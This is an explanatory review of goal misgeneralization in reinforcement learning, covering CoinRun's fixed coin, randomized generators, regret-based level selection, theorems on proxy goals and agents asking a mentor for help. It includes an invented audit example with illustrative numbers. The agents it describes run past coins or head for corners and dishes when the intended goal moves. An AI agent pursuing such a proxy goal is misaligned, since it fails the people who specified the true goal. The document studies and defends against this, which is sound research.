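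The method may also be weakest where a tester needs it most. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network develops features people can understand only for the aspects of its training levels that vary. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies, and the features they could interpret detected objects. The features in other layers were much harder to interpret. They call this hypothesis highly unproven, but if it is right, the hardest parts of a network to interpret will be those that deal with whatever the generator keeps constant. A strong response to something that shouldn't matter, such as a background object, is a good reason to run a behavioural test, but the test is still worth running when the only features found are easily understood object detectors.

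### A worked audit

This example uses an invented generator and illustrative numbers. Each level is a building with a red door, a green door, a blue door and a key that matches one of them in colour. The agent earns a reward for fetching the key and opening the matching door. Opening any other door ends the episode without a reward. The designer wants to know whether agents learn to match colours.

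To avoid very short levels, the programmer made the generator draw 20 random positions for the matching door and keep the one farthest from the key. It draws only one position for each of the other doors. That makes 22 random positions in all, and each is equally likely to be the farthest. Ignoring ties, the matching door is therefore the farthest of the three with probability

$$\frac{20}{22} \approx 90.9\%.$$

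The tester does not know about this regularity. The trained agent opens the right door in 880 of 1,000 unseen levels, a success rate of 88% with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ levels, this margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

The tester first trains a fully blind agent, which succeeds in 4% of levels, too few to cause concern. Next, the tester trains an agent on a version of the game that draws all keys and doors in the same grey. Without colour, the agent should open the right door at most a third of the time, but it succeeds in 86.1% of 1,000 levels, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Something other than colour must therefore indicate which door is right.

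To identify the regularity, the tester writes scripts that fetch the key and then choose a door by a fixed rule, and runs them on the 1,000 levels the trained agent has already played. "Open the leftmost door" succeeds in 334 levels, "open the nearest door" in 4, and "open the farthest door" in 909. The trained agent succeeded in 868 of the 909 levels where the farthest-door rule works, but in only 12 of the 91 where it fails. That is 13% (95% interval roughly 8% to 22%), which is worse than choosing a door at random.

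The tester then takes 400 new levels in which the matching door is the farthest, and makes an edited copy of each. The edit swaps the colours of the farthest and second-farthest doors, so a different door is now correct and everything else is the same. About 9% of ordinary levels have the edited arrangement, so the agent has seen it in training. As a control, the tester makes another copy in which the two wrong doors swap colours, which shouldn't matter.

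Because the agent plays both versions of each level, the tester can compare them pair by pair. If $b$ levels go from success to failure and $c$ go the other way, the success rate falls by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

| Change, 400 levels each | Successes before | Successes after | $b$ and $c$ | Fall in percentage points, with 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
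| Matching door no longer farthest | 382 | 40 | 346 and 4 | 85.5 ± 3.7 |
| Wrong doors swap colours | 382 | 381 | 9 and 8 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Door-colour directions removed from the network | 382 | 378 | 14 and 10 | 1.0 ± 2.4 |

In the first row, the agent opens the farthest door in 338 of the 400 edited levels, although that door is now wrong. Together with the control, this is strong evidence that the agent chooses by distance. The last row, which comes from editing the network, is weaker evidence because the network may have other ways to detect colour.

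The tester also tries 20 handmade levels, and the agent succeeds in nine. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 66%, which excludes the 88% it achieved on the generator's own levels but includes the rate expected from random guessing. From this result alone, the tester would know that something was wrong but could not identify the cause.

These margins account only for the random choice of levels, and they apply to one trained agent. Agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different habits, so the tester trains four more and repeats the first edit. The five agents' success rates fall by 79, 83, 85.5, 88 and 90 points. The average drop is about 85 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 90.

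A tester who tries many edits will also get false alarms. If 20 independent edits make no real difference, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 95% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Any edit that looks suspicious therefore needs a second test on new levels. A fall of 85 points would not be a false alarm, but a fall of 4 points might be.

The programmer then changes the generator to choose all three door positions in the same way, and the tester trains a new agent on the version with grey keys and doors. If no other clue remains and the agent navigates as reliably as before, it should succeed in about 32% of levels. With 1,000 test levels, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so a result of 40% would mean that the levels still contain a clue.

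## How have designers randomized regularities away, and how much is enough?

OpenAI's released version of CoinRun still puts the coin at the far right of every level. Researchers have made modified copies that place the coin randomly. In their experiments, modest randomization was sometimes enough to stop agents from ignoring the coin, but a similar experiment with mazes needed much more.

### Who moved the coin

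In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues described a coin that appears on the far right, and *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation for version 0.10.7 of the Procgen package, still places it there. Users can choose the seeds, the difficulty and whether the game draws backgrounds, but not the coin's position. The coin is also at the far right in a version for Gymnasium, a newer software interface for reinforcement learning, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments (Gymnasium port)*.

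OpenAI removed the speed squares when it moved CoinRun into Procgen, which made the game significantly harder. But it has chosen not to fix known faults in the released suite, because fixes would make published results harder to reproduce. The coin's position isn't on its list of faults, but moving the coin would also make those results harder to reproduce.

Procgen usually places objects uniformly over the valid locations, but the coin in CoinRun has a fixed position. CoinRun was the only game in the warm-up round of the 2020 competition that Mohanty and colleagues describe, and one of the games in every later round, so entrants developed their methods partly on a game with this regularity.

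Lauro Langosco and Jacob Pfau wrote the modified games for the goal misgeneralization experiments, and the team published them as procgenAISC. Their CoinRun can put the coin anywhere the agent can reach. Shah and colleagues made their own version, in which the experimenter sets how far along the level the coin may appear. The program picks a horizontal position in that range and drops the coin until it lands on something solid.

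### Four results on the amount of variation

Both groups varied how much the training levels departed from the regularity. Shah and colleagues also ran a similar test in a small grid game with monsters.

| Experiment | Variation in training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin at a random position in 2% of levels | Agents ran past the coin to the end much less often |
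| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese in a region of size 1 to 16 at the top right corner | Agents relied on location until the region was quite large |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin in the last 20% of the level | Agents went for coins anywhere in the level |
| Monster game, Shah and colleagues | Episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 | Agents stopped collecting too many shields |

If the agents in the first experiment trained on 100,000 levels, as the team's agents usually did, 2% is about 2,000 levels. In an earlier version of the experiment, from 2021, 2% made the failure roughly a third as common, and larger percentages reduced it further. The test levels placed the coin at random, as those 2,000 did, so the experiment measures how many examples of the test condition an agent needs, not whether it can cope with positions it has never seen.

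Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run past it. Even agents trained without randomly placed coins ran past it less often than that. So ordinary training may have given them a slight tendency to go for the coin, which levels with randomly placed coins could strengthen.

The maze results were less encouraging. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region around the corner grew, but Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised by how long the agents kept heading for the corner even though the cheese was often elsewhere.

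Shah and colleagues tested their agents on coin positions absent from training. They placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so an agent trained on the last 20% saw coins at 80%, 90% and 100%. This range is small, but the coin was not at the very end in about two thirds of the training levels.

In the monster game, the agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. A shield protects it from one monster, which is destroyed. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes can do well by always preferring shields to apples. In 200-step tests, this agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step ones. The regularity came from episode length, so the designers could remove it by lengthening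 training episodes, without changing how the program places anything.

### Why the amounts differ

The percentage of unusual levels is a poor guide to how strongly training discourages a proxy goal. An agent that pursues the proxy also succeeds by accident in some of those levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of levels in which the coin has moved and $a$ the accidental success rate in them. Suppose that an agent seeking the coin would succeed in every level, and that an agent seeking the far wall fails only when it misses a moved coin. The wall-seeker's success rate is then lower by

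$$\alpha(1-a).$$

Armstrong and colleagues tested a blind baseline that got 55.5% of randomly placed coins. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $a = 0.555$, the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, which seems too small to change an agent's behaviour.

But if episodes last 200 steps on average, an agent trained for 200 million steps plays a million of them. About 20,000 have a moved coin, and a wall-seeker fails in roughly 8,900 of those. If only one level in 10,000 had a moved coin, it would fail about 45 times. Going for the coin also has no downside in ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, so nothing else in training offsets its small advantage.

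The maze agent had an easier way to cope with the variation. If the cheese is equally likely to appear on any of the 25 squares in a 5×5 region at the corner, it is away from the exact corner in 96% of levels, a much higher percentage than in the CoinRun experiment. But an agent can still do well by heading for the corner and going to the cheese once it is close. That habit barely hurts the agent's performance in training, but it fails when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. The network that Mini and colleagues studied, which had trained on a region of this size, behaved similarly. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

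Going to the corner first wastes more steps when the region is larger. In a 25×25 maze, a 5×5 region covers 4% of the squares and a 16×16 region covers 41%. With the larger region, the agent will often have to walk a long way back.

A similar habit would work much better for the CoinRun agent. An agent trained on coins in the last fifth of the level could learn to run right until it sees a coin and then collect it. This would work for every coin, because the character starts at the far left and the coin is always to its right. This may be why a narrow range of training positions was enough for Shah and colleagues. If so, their agent still relies on a regularity, because it has never had to look for a coin to its left. Starting the character in the middle of the level, with the coin on either side, would test this.

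The two groups also trained their agents differently. Shah and colleagues used almost 100 million training levels, a network with memory and a different learning algorithm. For each training run, they kept the version of the agent that scored best in periodic evaluations. They report average reward, while Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent missed the coin and reached the end. These results therefore don't show that 2% or 20% is a safe amount in general, or that one is a stronger treatment than the other.

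A designer who can edit the generator usually has little reason to look for the smallest sufficient amount of randomization, because placing the goal independently of the rest of the level is normally no harder in every level than in 2% of them. The smallest sufficient amount matters more for a regularity that nobody has noticed. The designer then has to hope that the generator breaks it often enough by chance, or that training can find the levels where it fails.

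*Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants* describes a method that reduces the need to label unusual levels by hand. The method uses levels with moved coins but receives no rewards in them. It looks for different reward functions that fit the original training data, and finds "go right" and "get the coin". It then shows a person a high-scoring image for each function and asks which image deserves the reward. In CoinRun, one answer is enough to choose between the two functions. Someone still has to build levels in which the coin is away from the end.

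### Generators with more settings

Later designers have tried to give researchers more control over what varies. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote the code of all 16 Procgen games to expose more than 200 settings, about 13 per game. These include map size, the number of sections in a level, the character's speed and the size of each reward. An experimenter can give different settings to games running in parallel and change them between episodes. A program can also read which settings a level used, so a tester can compare an agent's results across settings without labelling levels by hand. These changes make each game step only about 11% slower.

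None of the paper's example settings controls the position of a goal. For Ninja, where the mushroom lies at the end of the level, the example sets the minimum and maximum number of sections. An experimenter could vary these widely to get levels of many lengths, but the mushroom would still be at the end of each one.

US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* is a version of Procgen for testing agents outside their training conditions. The experimenter can withhold some characters, enemies, backgrounds or platform difficulties during training and include them in the test. For values with a natural order, the program can withhold the highest ones or some from the middle. CoinRun supports all four options but has none for the coin's position, so an agent could pass all of this version's CoinRun tests and still ignore a coin in the middle of a level.

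MiniGrid, a widely used collection of small grid tasks, also fixes the position of some goals. In its empty-room task, the goal is always in the bottom right corner, and the variants labelled "random" move the agent's starting position but not the goal. The goal is also always in that corner in the DoorKey task, where the agent must first find a key and open a door. These tasks are useful for checking that a learning algorithm works at all, but they are a poor test of whether an agent looks for the goal.

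Other designers randomize rules or goals as well as layouts. Craftax (2024), a survival game with a dungeon, shuffles the effects of its coloured potions in every episode, so an agent can't learn that a red potion always heals. The floors of the dungeon stay in a fixed order, however. XLand-MiniGrid (2023) generates the goal and some of the rules of each task along with the layout. The right object to seek changes from task to task, so an agent trained across them can't rely on always seeking the same kind. It could still learn regularities in how the program composes goals and rules.

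A newer reason to randomize is that a language model's training data may already describe the standard tasks. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) used a model that handles text and images to write reward functions for reinforcement learning agents. The model is supposed to work without prior knowledge of the goal, so they randomized the layouts and departed from the original versions of the environments. Unlike a coin that never moves, prior knowledge from the model's training could help even in the first level, so training on more levels would not remove it.

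### What randomization costs

Placing things at random can produce broken levels. About 7% of levels in Procgen's Jumper end after a single action because the rabbit starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot, and nearly all of these give no reward. Even a perfect agent would average a little over 9.3 points out of 10. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies in one step. A few Miner levels are impossible to finish because the player can't reach a diamond or the exit.

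A designer can run a program that checks whether each level is solvable and throws away those that aren't. But this filter can create a new regularity. Suppose that the generator puts the goal near the start in half of all levels and far away in the other half, and that 90% of the near goals and 50% of the far ones are reachable. After filtering, the near goals make up

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

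of the levels. The designer can restore the even split by choosing the goal's position first and redrawing only the layout until the goal is reachable. Levels with far goals will still tend to have more open layouts than levels with near goals, since those are the layouts that pass the check. An agent might learn to use this as a clue to how far away the goal is.

The modified versions of CoinRun could have similar side effects. If Shah and colleagues' program drops the coin from the top of the level, the coin never lies under a platform. Langosco and colleagues only used positions that the agent can reach, so their agents never had to decide that a coin was not worth pursuing. These choices are reasonable for those experiments, but someone reusing the levels to test a different ability should check whether the choices matter.

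Moving the goal also changes the difficulty. Suppose that a coin-seeking agent finishes 80% of ordinary CoinRun levels and that the danger is spread evenly along each level. Its chance of surviving each tenth of the level is then $q = 0.8^{1/10} \approx 0.978$. If the coin is equally likely to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the way along, the agent's success rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} q^k \approx 89\%.$$

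The score has risen by 9 percentage points, although the agent is no better at the game. A coin on a high platform could lower the score, since reaching it may take harder jumps.

Agents may also find the randomized task harder to learn. In the 2021 version of the CoinRun experiment, they died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins increased. Perhaps they had learned that running right was no longer enough but were not yet good at getting the coin. Longer training might fix this. Agents also ran past the coin to the end of the level less often, but part of that decrease may be because more of them died first.

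Changes like these make it hard to compare scores across versions, especially when a generator has many settings. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work, since two studies can use the same game with different settings and report scores that aren't comparable. They provide no standard test settings, and they warn that so many parameters can make the environments difficult to configure. A sensible compromise is to keep the old version, publish the randomized one under a different name, and report an agent's results on both. A large difference between the two scores would be informative if the tester also accounts for the change in difficulty.

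### Levels made by hand

Some designers avoid generators for the test. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet made the puzzles by hand. If one program generated them all, a developer could reverse-engineer it or train a system on an unlimited supply of its puzzles. The system might then score well by learning how the program makes puzzles, so its score would be weak evidence that it could solve unfamiliar ones.

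ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to these puzzles, takes the same approach with small games. People design the games, so an agent can't prepare by learning where one generator tends to put its goals. The agent also gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and what counts as winning.

Making levels by hand doesn't rule out regularities, because human designers have habits too, and hand-made levels take too much work to produce in large numbers. A hand-made test also stops being new once developers can train on it, while a generator can always supply more levels. The case for hand-made levels is therefore much stronger for a hidden final test than for training, where agents need thousands of levels to avoid memorizing them.

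An agent can exploit a generator's regularities even when the test games are hidden from entrants, if it trains on the same generator. In the 2020 Procgen competition, four secret games counted for half of the score in the second main round. Entrants submitted training code without seeing these games, so they couldn't tune their methods to them. The organizers then used the code to train new agents on the secret games. But each agent trained and was tested on levels from the same generator, so if a secret game had always put its goal in one place, the agent could have learned that without losing points.

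## Can training find the levels where a regularity fails?

A designer has to notice a regularity before randomizing it by hand. Alternatively, a second process can search for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. A regularity the agent relies on has probably failed in those levels, and training on them rewards the agent for changing its behaviour, even if nobody has identified the regularity.

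Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer supplies a generator but leaves some settings open, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. A program chooses those settings during training, based on how well the agent is doing.

### Choosing levels by regret

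The program needs a score for each level. It can't simply pick the levels where the agent's return is lowest, because many of those will be impossible. Dennis and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent obtains there. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\theta$,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A maze with a walled-off goal has zero regret because no policy can get any reward in it, while a maze that the agent could have solved but didn't has high regret.

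Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the lowest-return rule in a maze game. In most of their training runs, about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

Regret is hard to calculate because the best possible return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent and measuring how much better it does than the main agent in the same level. A third network builds the levels and receives that difference as its reward, so it gets no reward for a level that neither agent can solve.

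### One method, step by step

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, do without a network that builds levels. Their method, robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), draws levels from an ordinary random generator and stores the most useful ones in a buffer. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to try new levels or replay stored ones.
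2. If it tries new levels, the agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. High-regret levels go into the buffer, replacing those with the lowest estimates once it is full.
3. If it replays stored levels, it favours those with high regret and those it hasn't used for a while. The agent plays them and learns from the results, and the program updates their regret estimates.

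Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner of a maze because the cheese is nearly always there. Its regret is close to 0 in ordinary mazes and close to 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse never reaches it. If 1% of new mazes are of the second kind, a batch of 256 contains two or three. If the regret estimates are accurate, these mazes go to the top of the buffer, and the mouse trains on them far more than 1% of the time. Once it has learned to go to the cheese, their regret falls and other mazes take their place.

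The original version of the method also learned from the new levels, which made use of more of the collected data. But these levels are random, so training on them rewards an agent for doing well in typical levels, even at the expense of rare ones. Jiang and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of training uses levels chosen for maximum regret and the rest uses random levels, with returns between 0 and 1, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most $2(1-p)$. This bound is 0.2 for $p = 0.9$, but for $p = 0.5$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

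The bound assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the process choosing the levels can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Real training may never reach one. In experiments with mazes and car racing, though, agents did better on unfamiliar human-designed levels when they learned only from levels replayed during training.

### Two theorems about proxy goals

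These methods were meant to make agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the methods also prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. Since training rarely finds exactly the best policy, they consider every policy within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and in all the others, pursuing the proxy goal optimally is also optimal for the true goal.

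The first theorem is about maximizing average return over a fixed distribution of levels, as domain randomization does. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

For example, take $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and suppose that the best possible average is 0.90. Training could then end with any policy that averages at least 0.88, including one that pursues the proxy goal, which averages at least 0.89. If 95% of later levels are distinguishing and this policy loses 0.8 in each, it will fall short of the best return by 0.76.

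The second theorem is about minimizing the worst-case expected regret, an objective known as minimax expected regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any distribution over the same levels. This is because the policy in the theorem can see the whole level, so a single policy could play every level optimally, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution.

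With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a policy that loses 0.8 in only one training level in a million still fails the second test. The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the theorem. If the process choosing the levels only gets within $\delta$ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

The guarantee can also weaken a lot when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. Suppose some levels hide the goal behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. Nothing the agent sees shows which door is right, so even the best policy has a worst-case regret of 0.5. The agent could then lose up to 0.5 in levels where the goal is visible, and its worst-case regret would be no higher.

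Training can stall at this point because the process keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes this problem and proposes a refined objective that lets the agent keep improving in the other levels.

### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents run past it much less often. This is consistent with the first theorem, under which training could return a policy that pursues the proxy goal, because a policy that pursues the true goal meets the same threshold. Which one the agent learns depends on inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

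The theorem also doesn't guarantee that agents are safe when $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. If 3% of levels are distinguishing but an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses only 0.5 in each, the average loss is 0.015, which is below 0.02. A designer can't know $\varepsilon$ in advance, because it depends on how well a particular training run goes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found evidence that the biases matter. In one of their games, a mouse should reach a piece of cheese that usually lies on a dish. The agent observes several grids, one of which marks the cheese. When only one grid marked the dish, even domain randomization produced fairly robust agents with a small share of distinguishing levels. When more grids marked the dish, these agents were much more likely to go to the dish instead of the cheese. The rules for the cheese, dish and walls stayed the same, so only the representation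 differed.

### Grid-world experiments

That game is one of three they built to test the theory, all on a 13×13 grid with random walls. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish to encourage agents to learn the wrong goal.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
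| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. The agents that failed still played ordinary levels well, but in the distinguishing levels they pursued the corner, the dish or surplus keys. This shows that they had learned the wrong goal, not just failed to learn the game.

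They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and with ACCEL, a method that also makes random edits to replayed levels and keeps those with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could change the walls or move the mouse, for example, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each of the two regret-based methods was run with two measures of regret. One estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever obtained in the level minus its current average return there. The other was exact because it used the best possible return for each maze, which a program computed. Most games are too complex for this computation, so the exact measure indicates what a better estimate could achieve.

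In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. Domain randomization failed at 1%, even though the agent had trained on about 15,600 distinguishing levels, assuming each parallel game got a new level in every update. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

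ACCEL probably does better because it can fill its buffer with edited copies of the few distinguishing levels it finds. If only 0.001% of generated levels are distinguishing, robust PLR would draw about 31 of them among the 3.1 million new levels in a run of 200 million steps, for a buffer that holds 4,096.

The regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomization because the agents also played levels without learning from them, but the extra time doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

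### Where regret-based training failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret, apparently because the estimate relies on the agent having done well in a level at least once. Suppose an agent spends so long collecting keys that it always opens only one of the three chests. Its true regret is two chests, but its best result equals its average, so the estimate is zero. In an ordinary level where it averages two chests and once opened three, the estimate is one. The buffer then fills with ordinary levels, and ACCEL's edits make this worse by producing more levels like those already in it.

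The experimenters kept a maze fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares. Some agents that did well on average failed to collect it from particular squares. These agents were not within a small $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret, so the second theorem's guarantee did not apply to them.

All the methods failed when training had no distinguishing levels, unless the edits could create them. When ACCEL's edits could put the cheese anywhere, the agent learned the right goal even though the generator always put the cheese in the corner. This only helps if the designer thinks to include such an edit.

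### Better estimates of regret

According to Samvelyan, poor regret estimates can cause the selection to overemphasize levels in which the agent does badly because of randomness and overlook levels from which it would learn something. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites earlier evidence that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$ for a level that the agent solves with probability $p$. It selects levels by learnability instead. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and it is zero for a level in which the agent always pursues the wrong goal and fails.

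Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) start from a similar problem in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. In their mazes, a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, but in most random levels the agent can ignore the door and its key. One common estimate of regret is high when the agent does better than its critic expected, which seldom happens in the hardest levels. Another is high only if the agent gets at least one high return.

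Their own estimate is high when things turn out worse than the critic expected. Let $Q_j$ be the reward that the agent collects over the next $j$ steps plus the critic's estimate of what will follow, with the usual discounting. The estimated regret over $n$ steps is

$$\max_{0 \le j \le n} Q_j - Q_n.$$

If the critic predicts a return of 0.8 at some point and the agent then receives no reward, the estimate is 0.8. The method averages this estimate over different values of $n$ and over the whole episode. A critic that overestimates returns could give high scores to impossible levels, so the method assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved.

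With the two older estimates, prioritized level replay did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. With the new one, it did better than every existing method Mead and colleagues tried. A network that builds each level as the agent explores it did better still, especially when the training mazes grew from 13×13 to 21×21, but training took about four times as long. The tests measured whether agents could use a key, not whether they pursued the wrong goal. An agent would still have to solve a distinguishing level once by accident before this method selected it. That would be easy in CoinRun, where agents that ignore the coin often hit it anyway, but much harder in a large maze.

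Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, don't estimate regret at all. Their program makes a trial update to the agent after it plays a new level, measures how far the network's parameters move, and then discards the update. The score is

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. For a small step that follows the gradient exactly, this approximates how much the agent improves on the level. On unfamiliar grid mazes, the method reached an average of 96.4% over the middle half of its results, compared with 80.8% for the strongest alternative. But the theorem about minimax expected regret doesn't cover a method that selects levels by parameter change. If an agent always misses the goal and its critic has come to expect this, the update may also be too small for the program to select the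 level.

Results from mazes may not carry over to other tasks. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. No method was among the best on every robot and type of terrain. The table shows the percentage of levels in which one of the robots, the Unitree Go1, walked far enough without falling.

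| Training method | Random terrain, reduced difficulty | Types of terrain not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomization, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 |
| Domain randomization, easy levels only | 61.6 | 38.6 |
| Hand-designed curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 |

Choosing levels by estimated regret helped on this robot, but training on easy levels helped at least as much. A hand-designed curriculum that makes the terrain harder as the robot improves did best of the four methods. These experiments tested whether the robots could walk, so they don't show which method best prevents a robot from learning the wrong goal.

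### When the generator can't produce the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal. In the released version of CoinRun, the reward is correct in these levels, but training can't reach them. In other tasks, designers may be least sure what to reward in the rare situations where two goals diverge.

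Sometimes a designer has access to unusual levels but no rewards for them. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method described earlier, which uses such levels to form candidate reward functions. Their program explored 50 CoinRun levels with relocated coins, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It produced the two candidates, "go right" and "get the coin", from these images and those from ordinary levels.

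An agent can act on these candidate reward functions without knowing which is correct. A "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 new levels. For another agent, a person picked the correct reward function from two images. After another 100,000 training steps on that function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The prudent agent's gain over the blind baseline equals about 22% of the levels that the baseline failed, compared with 36% for the agent with human feedback and 8% for the standard agent.

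In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the agent with human feedback also turned back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that it was seeking the coin. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in levels with moved coins, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others can't easily check how it finds the candidates. It worked here with only two candidates, but a more complex task might have many, including some that a person can't easily tell apart by looking at an image.

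### Asking for help

A designer with no unusual levels could instead train an agent to ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins and let the expert choose its action whenever it asked for help.

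In the simplest versions, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when none of its actions had a high probability. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of this uncertainty. With each of them, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure did significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the far wall, and seldom when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

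They then used a program that detects unusual observations. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the image than on the image itself, where the coin takes up very few pixels. But asking the expert for help at random times did about as well as this and significantly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. This may be because random requests brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

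To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, though doing so would defeat the purpose in practice. Both did far better than the other methods and better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the first agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often lay.

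Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. That may be too strong, since they looked only at the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers could still contain information about the coin. Still, an agent can hardly ask for help about a misplaced coin if the part of its network that decides when to ask has no usable information about coins. Even a well-timed request helps only if someone who knows the true goal can answer it, and Trinh and colleagues did not reduce the agent's reward to account for that person's time.

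## Do templated tasks for language models have the same problem?

Templated tasks can contain exploitable regularities too. In the clearest case so far, a single rule answers 95% of the questions in a test of whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs. Training on such questions made a model much better at them but no better at a test with differently written stories. But training on other program-generated tasks did improve models' answers to real-world questions, so models don't always learn a shortcut from templated tasks.

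### How a templated task is made

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To train or test one with little effort, a designer can write a pattern with empty slots and have a program fill them at random and compute the answer. One pattern might be "[Name] has [a] apples and buys [b] more. How many apples does [name] have now?", with $a+b$ as the answer. With 1,000 names and numbers up to 100, this pattern yields 10 million different problems. A model can solve all of them by adding the two numbers, without reading the rest.

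The parts of a templated task correspond to those of a procedural level generator:

| Level generator | Templated task | Example: a story about people in a room |
| --- | --- | --- |
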